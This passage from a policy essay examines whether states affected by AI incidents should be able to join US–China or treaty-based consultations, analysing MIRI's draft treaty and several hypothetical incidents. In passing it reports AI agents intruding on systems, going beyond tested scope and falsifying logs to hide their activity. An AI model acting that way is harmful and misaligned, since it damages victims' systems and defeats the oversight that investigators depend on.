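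António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the declaration. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, told reporters that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate. He thinks the EU and the United States could act sooner by enforcing their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion. He is probably right about the speed, but enforcement in the United States would depend on American authorities and would not give Australia a role.

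In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked effective enforcement. Shutdown mechanisms could limit the damage from an incident, but the companies' promise does not give one government a claim on another.

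### The draft treaty from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Its Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. Parties would also restrict AI research and keep large groups of AI chips in monitored sites.

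An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, which could add others. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would handle monitoring.

Article XI, on disputes, is modelled largely on the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has three stages:

1. Any party may raise a concern about how another is carrying out the agreement, including an ambiguous situation or a suspected breach. It notifies the other party and shares the concern with the Director-General and the Council. The other party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
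2. If this does not resolve the matter, the concerned party may ask the Council to help clarify and adjudicate it. The Council must supply any appropriate information it has. It may ask the Technical Body to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The concerned party may also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, demand that the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These can include sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities.

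Scher and colleagues shorten the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline for an answer from ten days to five because events in AI can move quickly, and they think even five may be too many. They hope the procedure will be fast enough that worried governments will wait for it before using force.

In the first stage, any party has a right to an explanation without having to show that it has suffered harm. This right falls slightly short of a consultation right as defined earlier, because the other party can answer in writing instead of attending a meeting. The second and third stages go beyond consultation, since the Council can impose an outcome.

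#### An incident, hour by hour

Suppose the agreement is in force with a two-member Council. Brazil and Chile are parties, but Bolivia is not. Brazil's electricity grid operator finds that an AI agent has taken over accounts in its control network. The evidence points to an American company. The agent is more capable than any model the company has declared, so Brazil suspects an illegal training run. The agent has also entered the Chilean and Bolivian grids, where nobody has noticed it.

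| Time | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Monday 09:00 | Brazil notifies the United States, the Director-General and the Council | Article XI |
| Hour 36, Tuesday 21:00 | Latest time for the United States to acknowledge the notice | Article XI |
| Hour 120, Saturday 09:00 | Latest time for the United States to clarify | Article XI, if the five days run from Brazil's notice |
| Hour 123, Saturday noon | Brazil finds the answer inadequate and requests an inspection | Assumption |
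| Hour 147, Sunday noon | The United States and China both approve the inspection | Assumption, as the Council has no deadline |
| Hour 171, Monday noon | Latest time for the United States to open the site | Article X, 24 hours after the Council's decision |

If the five days run from the acknowledgement, the United States could answer as late as Sunday at 21:00. Even on the faster reading, inspectors might not enter the data centre until a week after Brazil's complaint. Article XI does not require the United States to have the agent switched off in the meantime, and an attack as short as the one on Hugging Face would be over before inspectors entered.

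The timetable also depends on Brazil knowing which country to ask. A government in Hugging Face's position in mid-July could not have named the responsible party, although it might have sent the same question to several countries.

The largest obstacle is that the Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States could block an inspection of its own company. The Council's other proactive decisions also need consensus, presumably including a finding that a member has broken the agreement. Articles III and XI do not require a member to recuse itself from its own case. So although Brazil is entitled to an answer from the United States, it cannot get a judgment against the United States without American consent.

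China learns about the incident at hour 0, because Brazil must share its concern with the Council. The United States and China also receive everything that the Technical Body collects. China's access to this information might deter an American ally from using Article XI. Australia, for example, might not want to question the United States if that meant telling China about a weakness in the Australian government's computers.

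A less serious incident might not qualify, because Article XI covers concerns about the implementation of an agreement on training, chips and research. If a model that the agreement permits broke into a statistics portal, the United States could answer that the intrusion had nothing to do with its obligations.

#### Parties outside the Council, and non-parties

Chile has the same right as Brazil to raise a concern, but it does not yet know that it has reason to. Article XI does not require anyone to pass Brazil's notice to the other parties. A separate article on technical reviews lets the Director-General share detailed information more widely if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. An intrusion into an electricity grid might not meet that test.

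Article III gives Chile another way to take part, because the Council may select additional parties to join its sessions, where they can debate and receive sensitive information. This is more than WTO rules guarantee a state that joins a consultation. But Chile cannot apply for a place, the draft has no test for whether a state's interest entitles it to one, and the Council does not have to explain why it excludes a country. Since the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could probably keep Chile out.

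Bolivia, as a non-party, has no rights under Article XI. It might hear of the incident if the Council asked it for information, which Article X allows. Parties could also take Protective Actions in Bolivia, as a last resort, if evidence suggested that someone was developing superintelligence on computers there. Unlike a party, Bolivia could not complain under Article XI that others had misused this power. Scher and colleagues may regard this lack of rights as an incentive to join, since they want nearly every country in the agreement.

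They also defend the small Council because the United States and China lead in AI, no agreement would work without both, and a body with few members can change the rules quickly. They expect that other states with significant power or influence over AI development may join. That basis for membership would help Britain or the Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking equipment, more than a country whose only claim to a seat was that an AI agent had harmed it.

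#### The version with a larger Council

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by two of MIRI's leaders, contains almost the same Article XI but a very different Council. The 15-member Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members that the parties elect for two-year terms. Decisions need a majority, so no country has a veto. Eight members could order an inspection in the United States over American objections, although the United States would still have a say in which inspectors came.

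This version also has a Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year and considers compliance matters that the Council reports. Chile could win election to the Council, vote for countries that shared its concerns, or learn about the incident at the Conference. The larger Council would make a fair decision more likely, but Chile still could not demand a place in the discussion between Brazil and the United States, because this version, like the one with two members, has no joinder clause.

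### Other proposed treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same basic limit on training, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, with a simpler procedure for disputes. Under Article XII, parties that disagree about the treaty "shall consult together" and seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means, with no deadline. Because the clause covers disputes between "two or more" parties, a third state could take part if it had its own dispute over the same matter, but not simply because the outcome would affect it.

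Much of Miotti's wording resembles that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the draft's stated models. The convention also lets its Executive Council help settle disputes, but Miotti's draft creates no council and leaves the creation of an international agency to later negotiations. Until that agency exists, a party that failed to get an answer could raise the matter at the yearly conference in Geneva.

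Miotti's draft has stronger provisions for warnings. Article VIII would set up a hotline for the leaders of all parties, whereas the US–China incident channel connects only two governments. Such a hotline could have carried a warning about an attack on several power grids. Parties would also have to report evidence of dangerous AI development, suspected breaches and other threats to global security, though the Medicare breach was almost certainly too minor to count as such a threat. The draft does not say who would receive most of these reports, but those about suspected highly dangerous systems would go to the UN Security Council.

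*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, whose listed provisions include no consultation or dispute clause. National AI safety institutes would examine models above a training threshold, and governments would have to pause the development of any model that an institute found unacceptably risky. This could prevent some incidents. However, Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction. Other countries would therefore depend on the institute in the state of origin. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to recognise one another's results, but a government that doubted a result would have no formal way to question it.

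The paper calls for incident reporting as preparation for a treaty. Companies would have to report harm from AI, and citizens could report it too, because evidence of actual harm might persuade the public and politicians that stricter rules were necessary. The reports would not be addressed to the affected state.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that an agreement to limit AI last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built large data centre took about that long, and parties might need to respond to a country outside the agreement that was catching up.

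Finke does not propose a consultation clause, but the withdrawal rules would affect one. A state of origin unwilling to answer questions about an incident could leave the agreement four months later if it could cite extraordinary events. Four months is ample time for a procedure like MIRI's, but not for an inquiry like the one into the Danube canal, which took about 18 months.

Finke also considers using incidents to decide when to relax the limits. If AI systems caused few incidents under the agreement, this would be weak evidence that more capable systems were safe. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. If the parties used this test, the cause of each incident would affect how long the limits lasted, so every party would have an interest in it. That interest would be a wider ground for joinder than harm. The test would also give governments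 that wanted looser limits a reason to hide incidents.

None of these drafts has an explicit joinder clause. Scholefield and colleagues also reviewed other proposals made since 2023 and organised them under headings such as risk thresholds, audits, verification and incentives, with no heading for consultation between governments. This suggests that drafters have given consultation little attention, although the full text of a proposal could contain a clause on it that the review doesn't mention.

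### The closest substitutes for joinder

The five questions about joinder can apply to five arrangements. The EU's AI Act, the two American state laws, the leaders' declaration, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and Finke's proposal have no consultation procedure that a third state could join.

| Arrangement | Who may ask to join? | On what interest? | Who decides? | What does the state receive? | What if it is left out? |
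|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Nobody | None stated | Nobody | A seat if the dispute reaches the Conference | It can negotiate over a dispute of its own |
| NIS2 network | Incident response teams of EU states | The incident may affect the state | No separate decision on admission | Technical information and discussion | No specific remedy |
| Scher and colleagues | Nobody, as the Council issues invitations | None stated | The United States and China together | A part in the debate and sensitive information | It can raise its own concern |
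| If Anyone Builds It | Nobody | None stated | Nobody | Compliance matters that the Council reports to the Conference | It can raise its own concern |
| Miotti | Nobody | None stated | Nobody | Discussion at the yearly conference | It can consult over a dispute of its own |

The NIS2 network has the best test of a state's interest in an AI incident, because a state can ask for information before it has proof of harm. But the United States and China, the main states of origin, do not belong to the network. Scher and colleagues' draft would include both and offers invited states the most, but it lets those two countries alone decide whom to invite.

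Turning that invitation into a right would require little new text. A clause could let any party apply to join if the incident may affect it, which is the network's test, and give the Council a day or two to accept or explain a refusal. The Director-General would also have to send all parties a short notice of each concern, because Chile cannot ask to join a discussion it does not know about.

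## The arguments for and against a right to join

Some of the sharpest criticism of private US–China talks on AI incidents comes from countries outside them. In India, The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) objects that the two leading AI powers have built "a private room for themselves" and left out the other 191 members of the UN. In Belgium, The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) warns of a "G2 managing its own incidents bilaterally" while Europe has no seat. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, is more concerned with feasibility. According to VOA, he told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

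None of the three sources proposes or opposes a right to join, or discusses a particular incident, but their arguments bear on whether such a right should exist.

### The case for joinder

The argument for joinder has four premises:

1. A state exposed to serious harm has a claim to a hearing from the governments that are deciding what to do about it.
2. Two governments talking in private can settle the matter at that state's expense.
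3. The state may hold evidence that the other two lack.
4. Notification alone does not protect it.

The claim to be consulted rests on a government's duty to protect its own people, which it can hardly do if it cannot question those who understand the danger. One objection is that states constantly make decisions that hurt foreigners without consulting foreign governments. When the American central bank raises interest rates, countries with dollar debts pay more, yet their governments take no part in its meetings. But the claim is limited to serious harm from a particular hazardous event, and the nuclear accident convention and the International Law Commission's articles already recognise such a claim where the danger is physical.

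An affected state's claim to consultation is against the state of origin. If American officials answered all of Australia's questions in one meeting, they would have consulted Australia, even if they were discussing the same incident with China in another. Exposure to harm therefore justifies a right to be consulted, but a right to join talks with other states needs a further reason. The Brussels Times makes a different complaint, that Europe has no say in how fast AI develops or under what rules, and a right to join incident talks would not fix that.

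The further reason could be the risk of a settlement at others' expense. Kucik and Pelc collect some blatant examples from trade. When the United States pressed Japan to open its beef market, Japan created a special category for beef that only the Americans exported and lowered the barriers only on that category. Japan later reserved a seaweed import quota for Korea alone. Malaysia and Singapore ended a dispute with a private deal whose existence became clear only years later.

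The objection that safety does not work like market access is right about retraining. If OpenAI retrains a model so that it stops breaking into websites, every country benefits, and the United States has no reason to reserve the improvement for one partner. But some easier remedies can leave other countries out. Washington could tell American companies to block their agents from a list of Chinese government addresses, which would protect only China. The two governments could also keep a software flaw secret until they had both repaired their own systems. And they could agree on a definition of "incident" that suited them, which is why The Tribune urges India to help shape the definition before the two powers settle it.

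These examples show that private deals can exclude others, but not how often they do. The main evidence on frequency is Kucik and Pelc's statistics on trade after early settlements. In 2022, Parsons and colleagues tried to reproduce seven of Kucik and Pelc's claims from the original data and code, and most but not all of the results matched. This is a reason for caution about the exact figures, besides the doubts about what trade can tell us about AI.

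The premise about evidence has become more plausible since the Hugging Face intrusion. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If agents can alter the records in one place, records from another country become a valuable check. An affected state could send its logs without attending any talks, but it may not know which logs matter until it hears what the others think happened, and it has less reason to share them if it gets nothing back. These are engineering concerns, however, so they support a place only in technical discussions, and only for states that have something to contribute.

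The case for the US–China channel partly shows why notification alone is not enough. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent wants the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, also in The Straits Times, reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expects contact points and emergency procedures to help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. A one-way notice can do little of this, because the recipient cannot ask what it means. If the two governments that know most about AI need to ask each other questions, governments that know less surely do too.

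An opponent of a right to join could answer that a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers is uniquely dangerous, while one between the United States and Australia is a nuisance. That justifies letting the United States and China talk first, but not excluding other states afterwards, unless those states can get the same answers through ordinary diplomacy. A close ally may be able to, but a country with little to offer either power could wait a long time.

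### The case against joinder

Someone who accepts much of this could still think that joinder would do more harm than good. The simplest reason is that large groups act slowly. The American diplomat Harlan Cleveland, whom Kucik and Pelc quote, asked "how do you get everyone into the action and still get action?" Even two governments can fail to make contact, as when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

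Delay might be even more dangerous with AI. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* argues that a misattributed cyberattack could escalate into a geopolitical crisis, because AI systems act quickly and the intent may be unclear. It considers incident notification and crisis communication the most feasible area for US–China cooperation. An American official who needs to tell Beijing that an attack was an accident should not have to wait for five other delegations.

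This objection is decisive against a right to join the first call, but consultations can continue for weeks after it. The trade studies that link more participants to fewer early settlements also concern bargaining, and officials have much less to bargain over when they are working out which servers an agent has reached. The objection becomes strong again if the talks turn to compensation or to limits on a company.

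The objection about secrets is harder to answer. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. China called the accusation groundless. If American officials believe it, they are unlikely to explain to a large meeting how a model works.

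In the US–China talks, the United States would already be dealing with the government it trusts least, so it could presumably tell an ally such as Australia most of what it was willing to tell China. Each new participant adds some risk of a leak, but an ally adds less than China did. China has more reason to worry, since many of the states that might ask to join are friends of the United States. The state that joins also risks exposing secrets, because it may have to explain which of its systems failed and how.

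Rivals might also claim an interest to gather intelligence. McGuire has said that in the Biden-era dialogue Chinese officials showed little interest in shared risks and that "their number-one priority is catching up to the United States in AI", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). This is one side's account, and it is evidence that a government may use a safety meeting for other purposes, but not that it would invent an interest to get into one.

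Even a strict test of interest would admit a rival that the incident had affected, and agents have entered so many systems that this could happen often. The safeguard then has to be a limit on what each participant receives. The same rule would also let the United States join consultations held by a rival. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) lists Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among those that have acted outside the intended scope of their safety tests. If Kimi agents broke into American hospitals and China was consulting another government about them, Washington would want to take part, even though it might prefer to refuse Beijing the same access.

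Finally, joinder could reduce the number of incidents that governments report. Suppose a state of origin alone knows about an incident. Reporting it costs the state c in embarrassment and lost business. If it stays silent, other states discover the incident with probability q, and the discovery costs it d. A crowd of states joining the talks costs it a further j, whether the incident came to light through a report or a discovery. The state does better by reporting if

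c + j < q(d + j)

In an invented example, a state loses 3 (c) if it reports an incident and 10 (d) if it hides one that is later discovered, and the chance of discovery (q) is 0.4. Without joinder, the expected loss from hiding the incident is 4, so the state reports it. If joinder adds a loss of 2 whenever the incident becomes known, the loss from reporting rises to 5 and the expected loss from hiding rises to 4.8, so the state hides it. If q were 0.5, the expected loss from hiding would be 6 and the state would still report. Joinder is therefore most likely to discourage reports of incidents like the Medicare breach, which only the company knew about for weeks, and least likely to matter when a victim such as Hugging Face has already raised the alarm.

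A treaty could restore the incentive to report by treating states more gently if they do. Suppose reporting earned the state of origin a few days of private consultation before other states could join, and this cut the burden of their joining to 1. The total burden would then be 4 for reporting and still 4.8 for silence. No one knows the real values, though, and a government might care much more about the risk of foreign bans on its companies' products than about who attends a meeting.

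All of this assumes that the two main states of origin would accept joinder. McGuire points out that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Only days earlier, Washington had stepped up its efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology. If other states insisted on access to the channel, the two powers might abandon it or stop using it for anything important.

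Welch argues that it is reasonable to expect at least a little of the two powers, since talks now can build channels they will need later. States that want a right to join could take the same approach, starting with consultations between the United States and its allies and leaving the incident channel unchanged. This is realistic, but it would not open the talks that critics of a duopoly most want opened.

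### Five designs short of a full seat

An affected state may not need a place in the original talks from the start. Several cheaper arrangements would meet part of its claim.

In a *parallel consultation*, the affected state opens its own talks with the state of origin, so the two states already consulting can keep their talks private. But the state of origin has to repeat itself, which is manageable with three affected states but impractical with thirty. It could also give each of them a slightly different account. A duty to give every state the same factual account would help, because the affected states could compare what they were told and detect a breach. Parallel consultation does not stop the original two states from settling the matter first.

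In a *technical session*, engineers from the consulting and affected states would discuss the flaw that the agent used, the traces it leaves and whether any copies are still running, but not who was to blame. Triolo told VOA that the US–China channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions, and the same people could brief other countries. Engineers will say little if what they say could be used in a compensation claim, so the rules would have to bar that use, even though a harmed state could lose useful evidence as a result.

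Small states may also have nobody to send. In their September 2026 declaration, the leaders asked that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Without such help, a technical session would mainly benefit countries that already have good cybersecurity agencies.

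A *delayed right to join* gives the consulting states a fixed period alone, perhaps three days, before affected states may enter. It suits crises in which two governments must first establish that neither has attacked the other. However, the consulting states can rush to finish before the period ends. To prevent this, the treaty could let them agree on emergency measures at once but bar any final settlement until the affected states had spoken. The consulting states would also have to send out urgent safety information immediately, since malicious code could spread during the delay.

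A *written summary* would tell other states what the consulting states had established and agreed. Kucik and Pelc's work supports this option because they blame the secrecy of outcomes more than the secrecy of talks. In one of their examples, the United States and the European Communities settled a dispute over hormone-treated beef after a WTO ruling. The settlement enlarged a quota for "high-quality beef", in terms that seemed to fit only the American product. Uruguay, another exporter, could raise an objection with the other WTO members in 2009 because the terms were public.

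A summary is useful only if it contains enough detail, and some WTO notices of settlement are just one sentence long. A treaty could require each summary to cover what happened, which systems are at risk, what the developer has changed, and which promises apply to some countries but not others. Both sides should have to sign it. After the Shenzhen summit, China published its account of the talks before the United States did, so for a time outsiders had only one side's version. Even a full summary would reach other states only after the talks, and it would not let them put questions to the participants.

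The last option is *representation through an international body*. One official would attend on behalf of all the affected states, ask their questions and report back. This would avoid most of the crowding, and in trade, the presence of even one third party seemed to restrain private deals. The official could come from the institution that the leaders' declaration asks UN members to explore.

A shared representative for the affected states would need to be neutral, which would be hard to arrange. In July 2026 China led the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which concentrates on open-source models and developing countries. India has not joined it and belongs instead to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology and supply chains. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's organisation listen to its talks, so the representative would have to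 come from a body that both accept. The affected states would also have to agree on the questions, and a small state's concerns could easily be ranked last.

### A port fails while two powers confer

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent built by an American company gets into the cargo system at Mombasa, Kenya's main port, and the cranes stop. Uganda and South Sudan are landlocked and import many of their goods through Mombasa. The agent passed through servers in China on the way, so the American and Chinese governments each suspect the other of an attack, and they confer over the incident channel.

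Letting Kenya join immediately would be a mistake, because the two powers need a few hours to rule out hostile intent and Kenya's presence would not help them do it. But Kenya needs help at once, and its port's records may show what the agent did. A technical session combined with a delayed right to join would meet both needs. The times below are assumptions.

| Time after the failure | United States and China | Kenya, Uganda and South Sudan |
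|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | Confirm that neither government ordered an attack | Receive a notice that an AI agent is involved and advice on isolating the cargo system |
| Hour 12 | Send engineers to a technical session | Kenya shares the port's records, and all three learn how to recognise the agent |
| Hour 72 | Open their talks to affected states | May join to discuss responsibility, compensation and prevention |

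Uganda and South Sudan mostly want to know when the port will reopen. They could attend the recovery part of the session and leave before the engineers discuss the flaw in detail.

The arrangement has drawbacks. The American company's engineers must explain the problem while they are still trying to fix it. China and Kenya learn something about how an American agent gets into industrial systems. For three days Kenya cannot ask either power who will pay, while businesses in Kampala lose money. The ban on a final settlement matters most to Kenya, because without it the two powers could agree on the second day that nobody was at fault.

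The other designs do worse. Three parallel consultations would make the same engineers answer the same questions three times during the outage. A written summary would arrive too late to help anyone restart a crane. An international representative could speak for Uganda and South Sudan at hour 72, but could not replace Kenya's engineers.

### Thieves steal a model that nobody has yet misused

Thieves copy the weights of an unreleased American model and move them to rented servers in Singapore. The United States and Singapore discuss seizing the servers. As far as anyone knows, the thieves have not yet used the model.

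Under the tests of interest, no third state qualifies in this case if it must show actual harm, but almost every state qualifies if it only has to show that the theft may affect it. A meeting of that many states would be useless for planning a seizure, and if a government was behind the theft, it could ask for a seat too. A technical session would have the same problem.

Other states mainly need a warning. After a short delay, the consulting states could send a written summary to every country's cybersecurity agency. It would describe what the model can do and how to recognise signs of its activity, but not where the investigators are looking. A state that later found the model in its own networks would have evidence of a specific interest and could join the talks.

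The difficult choice is how long the delay should last. Secrecy is useful while it helps the police recover the only stolen copy. Once the thieves have made other copies, secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation. One rule would be to end the delay after seven days or when investigators find a second copy, whichever comes first.

Seven days could still be too long for some models. Tech Times reports that Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could combine flaws into attacks without human expertise at each step. If the stolen model had similar abilities, a hospital in an unwarned country would be exposed all week. But an early warning could lead the thieves to move the weights before the police arrived. The United States would have trouble deciding impartially whether to give that warning, because silence also benefits an American company. An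 international body could decide instead, but then one more organisation would know about the operation.

### A small state faces a denial

Suppose an AI agent corrupts Fiji's tax records, and Fiji's investigators trace it to a model from a Chinese company. China's government replies that a customer in another country ran the model and that neither China nor the company is responsible.

A right to join helps Fiji only if China is already consulting another state. Fiji first needs its own right to consultation, so a parallel consultation is the obvious design. It would at least oblige Chinese officials to explain their denial. They might name the customer, which could show that Fiji should be asking a different country. But they could also repeat the denial and end the meeting, as accused states have done in arms control disputes.

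If Singapore had already opened talks with China about the same agent, joining them would be very valuable to Fiji. The two countries could compare records, and China would find it harder to dismiss matching evidence from both. Most of the risk would fall on Singapore, which might have been close to a quiet settlement, because China might now offer less or break off the talks. Singapore could reasonably prefer a technical session with Fiji alone, which would not need China's consent and would still show whether the same agent had attacked both.

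If China keeps denying responsibility, Fiji's best route is an international body that can appoint experts to examine the facts, as Romania secured in the Danube canal dispute. Fiji would then not need to match China's technical staff. The experts could probably establish from Fiji's records whether the agent used the Chinese model. To find out who was running the agent, they would need the company's logs, which China could withhold.

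A treaty could let the experts draw an unfavourable conclusion from such a refusal. That would discourage refusals, but it would also penalise an innocent state with real secrets to protect. The risk of error is serious because agents that falsify logs could make an attack appear to come from the wrong company. The experts would therefore need to publish how confident they were and what evidence they had not seen. Fiji might wait months for the experts to find that the agent probably used a Chinese model, without finding who ran it.
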